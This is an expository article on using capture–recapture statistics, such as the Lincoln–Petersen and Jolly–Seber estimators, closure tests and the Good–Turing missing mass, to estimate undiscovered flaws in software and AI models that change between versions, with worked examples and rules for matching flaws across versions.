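# Estimating remaining flaws while old ones are patched and new ones introduced

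## Counting hidden flaws from repeated discoveries

Capture–recapture is a family of statistical methods for estimating the size of a population that nobody can count in full. Ecologists developed it to count animals. For example, they catch and tag some of the fish in a lake, release them and fish again later. The share of tagged fish in the second catch is an estimate of the share of the whole population that they tagged. The same reasoning applies to flaws in software or in an AI model. If two independent searches find mostly the same flaws, there are probably few others, and the less the searches overlap, the more flaws both have probably missed.

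A flaw here means a defect, a security vulnerability or a repeatable failure of a model that investigators count as one unit under a stated rule. A round is a bounded period of searching, normally on one version of the product. A rediscovery occurs when a later or parallel search finds a flaw that someone has already found. Investigators use rediscoveries to estimate how many flaws nobody has found.

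### The estimate from two searches

Suppose a program contains N flaws, with N unknown. One search finds n1 of them, a second finds n2, and m flaws appear on both lists. The first search found the fraction n1/N of everything. If the second search draws a fair sample of the flaws, about the same fraction of its finds should already be on the first list, so m/n2 should be close to n1/N. Solving for N gives

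N = n1 · n2 / m

Schwarz and Seber (1999), in *Estimating Animal Abundance*, derive the formula this way and call it the Petersen estimator. Others call it the Lincoln–Petersen estimate or the Lincoln index.

Suppose one search finds 60 flaws and a second finds 50, including 15 that the first had already found. The first search found 30% of the second's flaws, so it presumably found 30% of all the flaws. Since 60 is 30% of 200, the estimated total is 200. The two searches together found 60 + 50 − 15 = 95 different flaws, which leaves an estimated 105 that nobody has found.

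A second derivation uses capture probabilities. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* (Briand, El Emam and Freimut, 1998) considers two inspectors who read the same document. Each has a capture probability, p1 or p2, which is the chance of finding any given flaw. On average the first finds N·p1 flaws, the second finds N·p2, and both find N·p1·p2. Multiplying the first two quantities and dividing by the third cancels the probabilities and leaves N, so the inspectors can differ in skill. In the example, p1 is 15/50 = 0.30 and p2 is 15/60 = 0.25.

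With only 15 shared finds, the estimate is sensitive to small changes in that number. It would have been 250 with 12 shared finds and about 167 with 18. Darroch (1958) derived a variance formula for this kind of study in *The Multiple-Recapture Census*, and it gives a standard error of about 37 here. The 95% confidence interval that Fewster recommends in *A Brief Survey of Capture-Recapture* then puts N between about 139 and 288, which means between 44 and 193 flaws are still hidden. If the two lists share no flaws, the estimate is infinite because it involves dividing by zero. Darroch prefers a small correction due to the statistician Douglas Chapman, (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which is always finite and almost unbiased. In the example, it gives an N of 193.

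### What the formula takes for granted

That interval accounts only for chance in who found which flaws. It does not account for errors that arise when any of the four assumptions is wrong.

The formula requires a closed population, meaning that no flaws are added or removed during the search. It does not account for patches between the two searches, which remove known flaws that the second search might have found again, or for new releases, which add flaws that the first search could not have found.

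The estimate also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find within a round, which is almost never true of software. Suppose 100 of 200 flaws are easy to find and 100 are hard. The first search finds each easy flaw with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.4, while each search has a 0.1 probability of finding each hard flaw. The searches still find 60 and 50 flaws on average, as before, but they share about 21 because both tend to find the same easy ones. The estimate therefore drops to 143, which is 57 too low. Fewster warns that capture–recapture results are often sensitive to such variation between individuals.

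The two searches must also be independent, meaning that a find by one doesn't change the other's chance of finding the same flaw. Two teams that run the same scanner with the same settings will find mostly the same flaws, which lowers the estimate. The estimate rises if the second team reads the first team's report and deliberately looks elsewhere. If that team's 50 finds included only 5 from the first list, the formula would give 600.

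Finally, investigators must recognise a known flaw when they find it again. Schwarz and Seber mention animals that lose their tags and tags that observers overlook. In software, the usual equivalent is two bug reports that describe one flaw in different words. If investigators miss 5 of the 15 matches in the example, they estimate 300 flaws instead of 200.

Two searches are not enough to detect any of these failures. They yield three counts, all of which are needed to estimate the three unknowns (N, p1 and p2), so no data remain to test the formula. More searches make it possible to detect some failures, but not all. Darroch, whose method allowed any number of samples, admitted that he had found no satisfactory test of whether tagged and untagged animals were equally easy to catch.

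### Inspections, where the flaws hold still

Capture–recapture came to software through inspections, in which several people read a design, requirements document or piece of code and list its faults before anyone builds or tests further. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, date its arrival to 1992. Briand and colleagues credit Eick and colleagues, who used it to estimate how many defects remained in a software design after review, to help decide whether to inspect it again.

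An inspection suits the method because the text does not change while people are reading it. Briand and colleagues tested their estimators on two requirements documents for satellite ground software at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Inspectors read the documents separately, and nobody corrected anything while they read. The documents changed between the experiment's two runs, so the researchers treated them as four documents and never compared flaws found before the change with flaws found after it.

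Even with a closed population, the results were mixed. The same researchers had earlier found that the most suitable models for inspections allowed some defects to be harder to find than others, and Ahrefors and colleagues report that most evaluations recommended one estimator of that type. But Briand and colleagues also found that many capture–recapture models were usually accurate but occasionally gave estimates that were far too high or too low. An inspector with a single document has no obvious way to tell whether its estimate is accurate.

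Software in use rarely stays the same. In *Vulnerability Forecasting*, Leverett, Rhode and Wedgbury (2020) describe a security version of the two-search method, in which reviewers look for vulnerabilities, leave them unfixed, and wait to see which ones the quality-assurance team finds again. They point out that this estimates how many remain in a static codebase, and that the estimate may be of little use if developers are adding vulnerabilities faster than anyone fixes them.

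### Births, deaths and capture histories

Ecologists already had words for a population that changes under study, and most of them carry over.

| In ecology | In software or an AI model |
|---|---|
| Animal | Flaw |
| Capture occasion | Round |
| Mark or tag | The record by which people recognise a known flaw |
| Recapture | Rediscovery |
| Birth | New code or retraining introduces a flaw |
| Immigration | A flaw arrives inside someone else's code, such as a library |
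| Death | A patch, a rewrite or retraining removes a flaw |
| Emigration | A flaw leaves the product along with the component that contains it |

A population that gains or loses members during the search is called open. The arithmetic is the same whether a new flaw was born or immigrated, so "births" (B) include all flaws introduced between two rounds and still present at the second. Survival (φ) is the chance that a flaw present in one round is still present in the next, regardless of what might have removed it.

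The analogy is weakest at capture. Darroch assumes that catching an animal neither kills it nor changes its later behaviour, but software teams mostly look for flaws in order to remove them. Ecologists call such removal "loss on capture". It is an occasional accident in their work, whereas a team that patches promptly removes nearly every flaw it finds.

With more than two rounds, investigators record a capture history for each flaw, with a 1 for each round in which searchers found it and a 0 for each round in which they missed it. A flaw found only in rounds 2 and 4 of four has the history 0101. Four rounds allow sixteen histories, but the data can contain only fifteen, because nobody ever found the flaws with the history 0000. Investigators are trying to estimate how many of these flaws there are.

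In a closed population, every 0 means that a round missed a flaw that was present. Suppose each of the four rounds finds any given flaw with probability 0.3. All four then miss it with probability 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, so the searchers find about 76% of the flaws at least once. If their combined list has 152 entries, the total is about 152/0.76 = 200. Like the two-search argument, which it generalizes, this method uses repeat finds to estimate how easily flaws are missed, then scales up the list.

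In an open population, a 0 is ambiguous. The first 0 in 0101 may mean that searchers missed the flaw or that it did not exist yet. The 0 between the two finds must be a miss, unless someone removed the flaw and then brought it back. A 0 at the end of a history may mean that the flaw has gone. Fewster gives the example of an animal caught in four of the first five rounds and in none of the next ten, which has probably died. The strength of that inference depends on the capture probability. At 0.3 per round, an animal that is still present escapes ten rounds in a row less than 3% of the time. At 0.05, it escapes all ten 60% of the time, so the zeros are very weak evidence that it has died.

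### Three meanings of "remaining flaws"

When old flaws are patched and new ones are introduced, the question "how many are left?" has more than one correct answer. For example, a company might release three versions of a product and search each version in one round. Version 1 has 100 flaws. Version 2 removes 30 of them and adds 20. Version 3 removes 20 more and adds 40.

| Flaws present | Version 1, round 1 | Version 2, round 2 | Version 3, round 3 |
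|---|---|---|---|
| Dating from version 1 | 100 | 70 | 55 |
| New in version 2 | 0 | 20 | 15 |
| New in version 3 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 110 |

The bottom row is the stock (N), the number of flaws present in a given round, whether or not anyone has found them. The superpopulation is all the flaws present in at least one round of the study, including those since removed, which is 100 + 20 + 40 = 160. A customer who never updated still has all 100 flaws in version 1.

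Now suppose the searchers have found 70 different flaws by the end of round 3. Of these, 48 date from version 1, and 30 of the 70 are still present in version 3.

| What "remaining" refers to | All flaws | Found so far | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stock in version 3 | 110 | 30 | 80 |
| The superpopulation | 160 | 70 | 90 |
| Version 1, frozen | 100 | 48 | 52 |

So the number of undiscovered flaws is 80, 90 or 52, depending on which flaws are counted. Someone deciding whether version 3 is fit to use needs the 80, plus whichever of the 30 known flaws still lack a patch. The superpopulation figure of 90 is wrong for that decision because it includes 10 flaws that disappeared before anyone noticed them. It is better suited to judging how many flaws a development process produces, though it still undercounts them because it omits any flaw that appeared and disappeared between two rounds.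 The frozen figure of 52 matters to people who still run the old release, or who kept a model's downloaded weights after the developer retrained it.

A frozen version of a program is closed, meaning that no flaws are added or removed. A team can therefore set aside a copy of any version, including the current one, run two independent searches on it and apply the Lincoln–Petersen formula. The resulting estimate describes that copy and goes out of date with the next release. But most records of discovered flaws span many versions, so using them requires a model in which flaws can be both added and removed.

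### How the open-population model arose

In 1959 Darroch came close to a full method for populations that change during a study. He extended his 1958 work on closed populations to allow for immigration or death, and when only one of these occurred, he obtained estimates and their variances. But in a real population, some animals die and others arrive in the same interval. A model that omits deaths must treat every marked animal that disappears as alive but uncaught, and one that omits arrivals must treat every newcomer as present but uncaught from the start. When Darroch allowed for both, the probability of the data became an unwieldy sum over possibilities. He could still obtain estimates by setting certain counts equal to their expected values, but he judged the general formulas for their variances too tedious to compile.

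George Jolly and George Seber each published the general solution in 1965, Jolly in *Explicit estimates from capture-recapture data with both death and immigration*. According to *A Conversation with G. A. F. Seber* (Barker, 2016), Seber spent the first year of his doctorate at Manchester under Darroch's supervision, and part of his thesis anticipated the result. Richard Cormack had published a related model in 1964, for a colony of marked fulmar petrels. A University of Kent note on the fiftieth anniversary describes the three papers as independent, but Jolly's opening paragraph cites Cormack, Seber and Darroch.

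The part of Jolly's work that matters most for flaws is his treatment of the ambiguous zeros. *50-Year-Old Curiosities* (Schofield and Barker, 2016) points out that he modeled whether an animal is still alive separately from whether anyone catches it. Nobody observes survival directly. But animals caught both before and after a given round must have been present during it, unless they left and returned, so the share of them missed in that round estimates how often trappers miss an animal that is present. The model can then attribute the disappearances that missed captures don't explain to death, and the surplus of new animals to birth. The same separation suits a flaw record, since developers determine which flaws are present and searchers determine which are found.

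## What fixed-population estimates return when flaws come and go

A team can apply the Lincoln–Petersen formula to searches of two different versions, but what the estimate measures depends on whether, between the searches, old flaws were removed, new ones were introduced, or both.

### Turnover between two searches

Suppose version 1 contains N1 flaws and the first search finds a fraction p1 of them. Each of these known flaws then has a probability φ of surviving into version 2, which contains N2 flaws in all, old and new. The second search finds a fraction p2 of those. On average, the counts are

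n1 = N1 · p1

n2 = N2 · p2

m = N1 · p1 · φ · p2

Survival enters the third line because nobody can rediscover a flaw that has gone. In the formula n1 · n2 / m, everything then cancels except

N2 / φ

So the estimate tends towards the current stock divided by the survival of the known flaws.

If flaws only disappear, and known and unknown ones disappear at the same rate, N2 equals φ · N1 and the estimate is N1, the number present in the first round. If flaws only arrive, φ is 1 and the estimate is N2, the number present in the second round. Schwarz (2025), in *The Petersen-Estimator (and much more) for Two-Sample Capture-Recapture Studies*, derives both results for fish. The results are symmetric because births become deaths when a record is read backwards, an idea that Nichols and Hines (2002), in *Approaches for the direct estimation of λ, and demographic contributions to λ*, take from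 earlier work.

| Change between rounds | Flaws in version 1 | Removed | Added | Flaws in version 2 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removals only | 200 | 40 | 0 | 160 | 200 |
| Additions only | 200 | 0 | 40 | 240 | 240 |
| Both | 200 | 40 | 40 | 200 | 250 |

In the last row φ is 0.8, and the estimate is 250 although each version has 200 flaws. With the capture probabilities used earlier, 0.30 and 0.25, the first search finds 60 flaws, of which 48 survive. The second finds 50, including 12 of the 48, so the estimate is 60 × 50 / 12 = 250. The two searches have found 98 different flaws, so the team would conclude that 152 are still hidden, when version 2 has 114 that nobody has found.

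The counts don't reveal the error, because a fixed set of 250 flaws, searched with capture probabilities of 0.24 and 0.20, would on average produce the same 60, 50 and 12. Nichols, Noon and colleagues (1981), in *Remarks on the Use of Mark-Recapture Methodology in Estimating Avian Population Size*, likewise warn ornithologists that when a population both gains and loses birds, the estimate is too high for both the start and the end of the study.

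The estimate of 250 can be too high even for the superpopulation, which here is 240 (the original 200 plus the 40 new flaws). Schwarz describes the result as the number of animals ever alive during the study, but this is true only if the newcomers suffered losses too. Nichols and Hines mention a wider definition, which also includes animals that came and went between sampling occasions. If 50 new flaws appeared just after round 1, and 10 of them vanished before round 2 at the same rate as the old ones, the wider definition gives 250. If a single release removed 40 flaws and added 40 others at the same moment, both definitions give 240, and the estimate of 250 doesn't correspond to any actual count of flaws.

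The error grows with the time between searches. If 90% of flaws survive each release, an estimate from two searches one release apart overstates the current stock by 11%. If the searches are five releases apart, only about 59% of flaws survive (0.9⁵), and the estimate is 69% too high. Nichols and colleagues recommend keeping the interval short. A software team can also retest every known flaw on version 2, which most ecologists cannot do with their populations. In the example, retesting would show that 48 of the 60 flaws remain, and the estimate would be 48 × 50 / 12 = 200, which matches the current stock.

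### When the team patches what it finds

The analysis so far assumes that known and unknown flaws disappear at the same rate. This may be a fair assumption when code is rewritten without particular flaws in mind, but it is a poor one for patching, because developers mostly fix the flaws they know about.

Suppose version 1 has 200 flaws and the first search finds 60. Developers patch 48 of them, which leaves 12 known flaws. The 140 undiscovered flaws remain, and the new version adds 8, so version 2 contains 12 + 140 + 8 = 160. A second, more thorough search finds half of these, or 80 flaws, of which 6 were already known.

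The naive estimate is 60 × 80 / 6 = 800. This is again N2/φ, the 160 flaws in version 2 divided by the known flaws' survival rate of 12/60, or 0.2, which counts each flaw five times. Schwarz gives a formula for fish that survive less well after tagging, which yields 760 here. The other 40 comes from counting the 8 new flaws five times each.

An estimate of 800 is alarming, and the estimate rises as the team patches more of the known flaws. Had developers fixed all 60, the second search would have rediscovered none of them and the estimate would have been infinite. Chapman's correction would have given a finite estimate, but one still far too high. With 148 flaws left and 74 of them found, it gives 61 × 75 − 1 = 4,574.

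The remedy is to count only the 12 known flaws that the second search could have found again. Schwarz similarly advises basing fish estimates on the number released with tags and leaving fish known to have died during handling out of the population. For the flaws, the estimate is 12 × 80 / 6 = 160, which is correct for version 2. The team now knows about 86 of those 160 (the 12 left unpatched and the 74 new finds), so 74 are still hidden. The naive estimate would have been 666 hidden flaws.

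But the corrected figure depends on 6 rediscoveries. Each of the 12 known flaws had an even chance of being found again, so 4 or 8 rediscoveries would have been unremarkable. With the same 80 finds, the estimate would then have been 240 or 120. According to Schwarz's planning guide, an estimate accurate to within 50% needs about 16 recaptures. To get that many at this capture probability, the team would have had to leave about 32 known flaws unpatched. The correction also requires the known flaws left unpatched to be as easy to find as the rest, which is doubtful if developers postponed fixing the obscure ones.

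### Which departures from closure matter

*Robustness of closed capture-recapture methods to violations of the closure assumption* (Kendall, 1999) examines several ways in which animals might enter and leave a study area. If capture probabilities vary only with time, and animals either only arrive or only leave, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is unbiased for the superpopulation. This agrees with the table above, since the superpopulation is the first stock when nothing arrives and the second when nothing leaves.

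Kendall also found that completely random movement in and out of the area causes no bias, though it reduces precision. An equivalent here might be 200 flaws, each of which depends on a setting that is on in half of all rounds, independently of earlier rounds. About 100 are present in any round. A known flaw has a 0.5 chance of being present in the next round, so N2/φ is 100/0.5 = 200. The estimate is correct for the whole pool, but a team that took it as the number currently present would overestimate by a factor of two.

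The result changes if presence in one round makes presence in the next more likely, which Kendall calls Markovian movement. Suppose half the settings are on at any time, as before, but a setting that is on has a 0.9 chance of staying on. The estimate is now 100/0.9, or about 111, which is neither the number present nor the size of the pool. Kendall found bias under Markovian movement, and also when each animal could enter once and leave once. Software flaws usually follow that last pattern, since one release introduces a flaw and a later one removes it for good. The reassuring result about random movement therefore applies to few of the changes developers make.

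Kendall found further bias when animals differed in how easy they were to catch, or reacted to being caught. Closed models can partly handle such differences, and Stanley and Richards (2005), in *A program for testing capture-recapture data for closure*, say this is why ecologists prefer them to open models for estimating population size. This is a reason to check whether a data set is close enough to closed before rejecting closed models.

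### Testing for closure

Stanley and Burnham (1999), in *A closure test for time-specific capture-recapture data*, offer a formal test of closure for studies with more than two rounds. It compares how well two models fit the same capture histories. The first assumes a closed population in which capture probability may change between rounds but is the same for every animal within a round. The second, the Jolly–Seber model, also allows births and deaths. The test rejects closure if the second model fits better by more than chance would likely explain.

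Investigators can also break the test result into separate parts for losses and additions. RDocumentation's *closure.test*, the manual page for a function that runs the test, lists comparisons with two intermediate models, one without recruitment and one without mortality. If the model without recruitment, which allows only losses, fits much better than the closed model, something probably disappeared. If the full Jolly–Seber model fits better still, something probably arrived as well.

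According to Stanley and Burnham, the test is best at detecting permanent departures, less good at detecting arrivals, and worst at detecting temporary departures. This suits software, because a successful patch is a permanent departure. The test is much more likely to miss a temporary departure, such as a flaw that disappears while a feature is switched off and returns with it.

However, a test can reject closure even if no flaw came or went, because unequal capture probabilities can also make the closed model fit badly. Pollock (1981) reported in *Capture-Recapture Models* that earlier closure tests had trouble distinguishing unequal capture probabilities from turnover and often failed to detect real departures from closure. Searching a frozen copy of the software can help distinguish the two. If the test rejects closure there, the likely causes are unequal capture probabilities or searches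 that influenced one another.

Passing a closure test can mean very little when the sample is small. *Scent Lure Effect on Camera-Trap Based Leopard Density Estimates* describes two surveys that photographed 15 leopards 40 times and 14 leopards 39 times. The Stanley–Burnham test did not reject closure in either, with p-values of 0.26 and 0.66. With so few animals, a test could easily fail to detect one or two arrivals or departures. The function that RDocumentation describes also drops any table with an expected count below 2, so a sparse record of rediscoveries may contribute almost nothing to the result. A team that knows it has shipped patches should rely on its change log rather than a non-significant test.

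### The share of one-off reports

A different method estimates the probability that the next report will concern a flaw nobody has reported before, rather than the number of hidden flaws. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass. If n reports each record an encounter with a flaw, and s flaws appear in exactly one report, the estimate is s/n. I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

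For example, 1,000 crash reports might include 10 flaws that appear once each. The Good–Turing estimate is then that flaws not yet seen cause about 1% of crashes, which is different from 1% of flaws being unseen. There might be thousands of unseen flaws, provided that together they cause only about 1% of crashes.

Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, explain why the method works. They set aside one report and check whether its flaw appears in any of the others. If it does not, that report would have been a new discovery. When they repeat this for every report, the share of new discoveries is exactly s/n. The argument requires each report to be an independent draw from the same distribution, so that the report set aside can stand in for the next one to arrive.

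Real reports may come in runs, for instance if a user restarts a program and hits the same crash several times. Pananjady and colleagues consider an extreme version in which each report usually repeats the one before. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common flaws and 1,000 reports, and each report has a one-in-ten chance of being a fresh draw. The reports cover about 100 flaws, so the missing mass is about 99%. But a flaw is normally reported exactly once only if both that report and the next are fresh draws, so s/n is about 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Their estimator sets aside a window of neighbouring reports along with the chosen one. This deals with runs, but it still assumes that the long-run frequencies of the flaws stay fixed, and a new release can change them suddenly.

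Patching flaws quickly causes the opposite error. If developers fix every flaw after its first report, and users receive the fix at once, no flaw can be reported twice, so s/n is 100% however few flaws are left.

### A proposed release bound, and bugs behind other bugs

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose using s/n to decide when software is ready for release. They argue that a count of remaining defects is the wrong thing to estimate, because ten defects in an obscure menu may affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. A developer would keep testing until s/n fell below the risk they were willing to accept.

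Their argument that s/n is an upper bound starts from a model in which every flaw seen at least twice has its own probability, while the s flaws seen only once come from a reservoir of countless very rare ones. For the same total probability Q, the reservoir makes the data at least sˢ times as likely as s separate flaws would. The most likely value of Q is then s/n. In reality, some flaws seen only once are fairly common, so the method tends to overstate the unseen share.

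A direct calculation confirms that s/n overestimates the missing mass on average. A flaw responsible for a share p of encounters contributes p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the average of s/n and p(1 − p)ⁿ to the average missing mass. The first is always larger, though the difference is tiny for rare flaws.

If n counts crash reports, the bound applies to the next crash report. It applies to the next user only if each user contributes one observation, including users who encountered no flaw. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge that public bug trackers are unsuitable, because people file most defects only once, however many users encounter them. They recommend automatic crash or beta-test data.

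In software, unlike in animal populations, one bug may also hide others by blocking access to the code that contains them. Nobody can encounter the hidden bugs until developers fix the first one. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that only users who reach the blocking bug could ever encounter the hidden ones. If 2% of users reach it, the hidden bugs can affect at most 2% of users, so an estimate that includes the blocking bug already covers the hidden ones, however many there are.

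This is right when the door is itself undiscovered, because its 2% is then part of the missing mass, but it fails when the door is a well-known bug that developers fix before release. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 crash reports concern the same crash on opening the export menu, and 10 other flaws appear once each. The estimate is 1%, and the export crash adds nothing to it because only flaws reported once count. After developers fix the crash, half of the people who used to hit it run into a second bug inside the menu, so 15% of encounters now involve a flaw that nobody had reported.

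A safe ceiling must also include the fixed bugs, because anyone who meets an unreported flaw after the fix would previously have met either an unreported flaw or one of the fixed ones. In the example, the ceiling is about 1% + 30% = 31%, assuming the fix introduces no new flaws. Teams tend to fix the most frequently reported bugs, so the added term will often be large.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call their estimate a snapshot, valid for the software in its current state. The argument about doors holds for an unrepaired build, because nobody gets past a known bug that is still there. But they also describe beta testing as a cycle in which developers repair what users report and then decide whether to release, so the released build is the repaired one. Their simulations do not show whether the estimate holds for that build, because they used fixed sets of 20 bugs, none of them hidden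 behind another.

### Pooling reports across versions

A team with too few reports may want to combine those from several versions. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge that an archive spanning many releases mixes several populations, but they do not work out how this affects the bound.

Suppose version 1 produced 900 reports, 9 of them about flaws that nobody else reported. Version 2, which contains a lot of new code, has so far produced 100 reports, and 10 of these are the only report of their flaw in either version. If we pool the reports, the estimated chance that the next one concerns an unreported flaw is 19/1,000, or 1.9%. For someone using version 2, the estimate is 10/100, or 10%, but the pooled estimate is lower because most of its reports come from version 1.

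Pooling can also push the estimate up. If version 1 had left 90 one-offs, all since patched, and version 2 had produced only one in its 100 reports, the pooled figure would be 9.1%, against 1% for the current version. The pooled estimate is an average of the versions' one-off shares, weighted by number of reports, so it falls below the current version's share whenever the older versions had a smaller one. It is then no longer an upper bound for the current version.

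Setting aside one report at a time still works if the team sets aside only reports from the current version and checks each against all the others, old and new. The estimate is then the number of flaws whose only report came from the current version, divided by the number of reports on that version. This calculation gave the 10% in the example. Old reports still help the team recognise known flaws, but they no longer inflate the denominator.

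### A bound on average is not a bound in each sample

Even without turnover, s/n is an upper bound only on average. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas prove that the average of s/n is at least as large as the average missing mass, but a developer has only one sample, in which s/n may be below the missing mass.

In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs, the estimate after 25 encounters averaged 29.3% and the true value 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as large as the true value in only 53% of samples. This rose to 57% with 50 encounters and 89% with 100. By 100 encounters, however, all 20 bugs had appeared in about 89% of samples, and an estimate cannot fall below a true value of zero. In the other 11%, at least one bug was still hidden, so the true value was at least 5%. The estimate nearly always fell short in these samples, because reaching 5% required at least five bugs seen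 exactly once, and the average was 0.6.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas mention that a developer can allow for sampling error separately. The allowance has to be large. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate at about 0.61/n, which means a typical error of up to 16 percentage points with 25 reports. By Chebyshev's inequality, adding a crude margin of the square root of 12.4/n to the estimate gives an upper limit that holds in at least 95% of samples, whatever the frequencies of the flaws. With 1,000 independent reports the margin is 11 points, so an estimate of 1% becomes a limit of 12%. With 10,000 reports the margin is 3.5 points.

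Only reports on the current version count towards that n, so each release resets it to zero. The margin is therefore widest just after the code changes.

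## Deciding what counts as the same flaw in two versions

Every estimate so far has depended on a count of rediscoveries, so someone has to decide which finds are rediscoveries. This can be hard even on a single version. It is harder across versions, because developers rename and move code, and a patch may remove only part of a flaw.

### What to record

An open-population estimate needs five kinds of information:

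- the version searched in each round
- the search effort, such as hours of work or number of automated runs, and who or what did the searching
- every find, including duplicates, with its round and its finder
- the date of each fix and the first version that contains it
- the result of retesting each known flaw on every later version

Without the effort, nobody can tell whether a drop in finds means fewer flaws or less searching.

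Many bug trackers keep one entry per flaw, and staff delete later reports as duplicates. This suits developers, who need to fix each flaw only once, but it removes the record of rediscoveries. If two searches find 100 flaws each and share 40, the tracker has 160 entries, each apparently found once. An estimate based only on that list would count no rediscoveries and be infinite. Merging duplicates does no harm if the tracker keeps the details of each report. The bug-finding system in *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026), for instance, merges duplicates but combines the information about where they came from.

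Totals for each search are not enough either. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical runs of an AI bug finder on one snapshot of Pillow, an image library. Each run reported between 125 and 147 findings, but the findings differed between runs. A second run added 32 new findings on average, which a log of totals would not have shown.

Some reports describe several flaws, so *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) splits each report into single claims, each linked to the original, before looking for duplicates.

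Retests need repeating because some flaws reproduce only some of the time. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, had AI agents look for flaws in Windows and replayed each agent's demonstration four times on fresh machines. Of 248 accepted findings, 186 crashed the system every time and 62 only sometimes. A single replay would have reproduced about 89% of them, so a team that retested each flaw once would record about 11% as gone when nothing had changed. The settings also matter, since 19 reports reproduced only with a Windows checking tool turned off and five only with it on.

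### Four rules of identity for code

The simplest rule counts two finds as the same flaw if they produce the same crash. Tools usually compare call stacks, the chains of functions that were running when the program failed. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) tested this on a small utility that automated tools had crashed with 57,142 different inputs. The researchers ran every input on 812 later versions of the program to see which change stopped which crash. Nine fixes accounted for nearly all the inputs, but the inputs had produced 595 different stack signatures. About 16% of the signatures belonged to more than one bug, so the rule both splits single flaws and merges different ones.

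More recent tests show the same two errors. In *GPTrace*, Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on crashes from 50 known bugs. In one program with eight bugs, a stack-matching tool formed 825 groups, while another method put every crash in a single group. Their method, which uses a language model to compare crash reports, formed 22. Splitting is especially harmful to capture–recapture. If a flaw produces ten equally common stacks and two searches each keep one of its crashes, the stacks will match only one time in ten.

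A second rule compares the faulty lines of code. Because one function can contain two different mistakes, *PROBE* (2026) instructs its AI judge to treat identical code snippets and overlapping line ranges as weak evidence that two flaws are the same.

Reviewers can instead ask whether two reports have the same root cause. Kim and colleagues look for the earliest operation that went wrong, and count two reports as duplicates only if one minimal fix would block both. Their AI judge correctly grouped 48 reports of ten known bugs, whereas grouping by call stack would have produced 20 groups. The test did not include matching flaws across versions, where the code has changed.

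Under the remaining rule, two flaws count as the same if one fix removes both. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern public identifiers for vulnerabilities, tell assigners to give separate identifiers to vulnerabilities that developers can fix independently, and to assign a single identifier when in doubt. *PatchIsland* (2026) applies the idea automatically. It reruns each new crash against earlier patches and counts it as a duplicate if any of them stops it. The fix has to be minimal, because switching off a whole feature would make every flaw in it look like the same flaw. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, the researchers had to split one batch of changes into five fixes for this reason.

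The rules differ most when the code changes.

| Rule | After refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) | After a partial fix | After someone undoes a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same crash | New function names change the stack, so a known flaw looks new | Usually the same flaw, if the remaining inputs crash in the same place | Same flaw, if the surrounding code is unchanged |
| Same faulty line | Looks new unless someone traces the line through the version history | Looks new if the fix rewrote the line | Same flaw, because the old line is back |
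| Same root cause | Same flaw, if a reviewer can find the faulty operation in the new code | Same flaw, if the operation is still faulty | Same flaw |
| Same fix | Developers may have to adapt the old patch before they can test it | New flaw, because the old patch does not stop the remaining inputs | Same flaw, because reapplying the patch stops it |

Root cause is the best basis for matching flaws across versions, with saved inputs and patches as supporting evidence. Matching by root cause takes the most judgement, so reviewers should write down their reasons. Refactoring may stop a saved input from triggering a flaw that is still there, so the absence of a crash doesn't prove that the flaw was fixed.

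The CVE Program allows the unfixed part of a partly fixed vulnerability to keep the old identifier or get a new one. Either choice works if the team is consistent. Suppose version 2 has 200 flaws, including 60 known ones, of which developers have partly fixed 12. A search finds 50 flaws, a quarter of the total, including 15 of the 60. If the 12 keep their identities, the estimate is 60 × 50 / 15 = 200. If the team logs what remains of them as new flaws, 48 known flaws are left, the search finds 12 of those, and the estimate is 48 × 50 / 12 = 200. The second choice adds 12 flaws to the count removed and 12 to the count introduced, but doesn't change the total. If the team left all 60 on the known list but counted only 12 rediscoveries, the estimate would be 60 × 50 / 12 = 250.

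### Flaws that disappear and return

A flaw can disappear and come back, for instance when a developer withdraws a patch that broke something else. It is best to treat this as a temporary absence, keeping the flaw's entry and recording when it was gone. Suppose searchers find a flaw in round 1, a patch removes it before round 2, and they find it again in round 3 after someone undoes the patch. With a temporary absence, this is one flaw with the history 101, and the last find is a rediscovery. If the record showed a death and a birth instead, there would be two flaws with the histories 100 and 001, the superpopulation would be larger by one, and the last find would count as a first discovery. A birth is the right description only if a developer makes a similar mistake again in new code.

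Keeping one entry for a flaw that disappears and returns creates a different problem, because the Jolly–Seber model assumes that departures are permanent. *Demographics, reproduction, growth, and abundance of Jollyville Plateau salamanders (Eurycea tonkawae)*, a study of salamanders in Texas, calls this the hardest of the model's assumptions to meet. If a flaw is found in round 1, absent in round 2 and found again in round 3, its history is 101, and the model would count the 0 as a miss. Suppose 50 flaws turn up in both rounds 1 and 3, and searchers find 20 of these in round 2 as well. The capture probability for round 2 appears to be 40%. But if retests show that 10 of the 50 were absent in round 2, searchers found 20 of the 40 they could have found, or 50%. If they found 60 flaws in total in that round, the estimated stock falls from 150 to 120.

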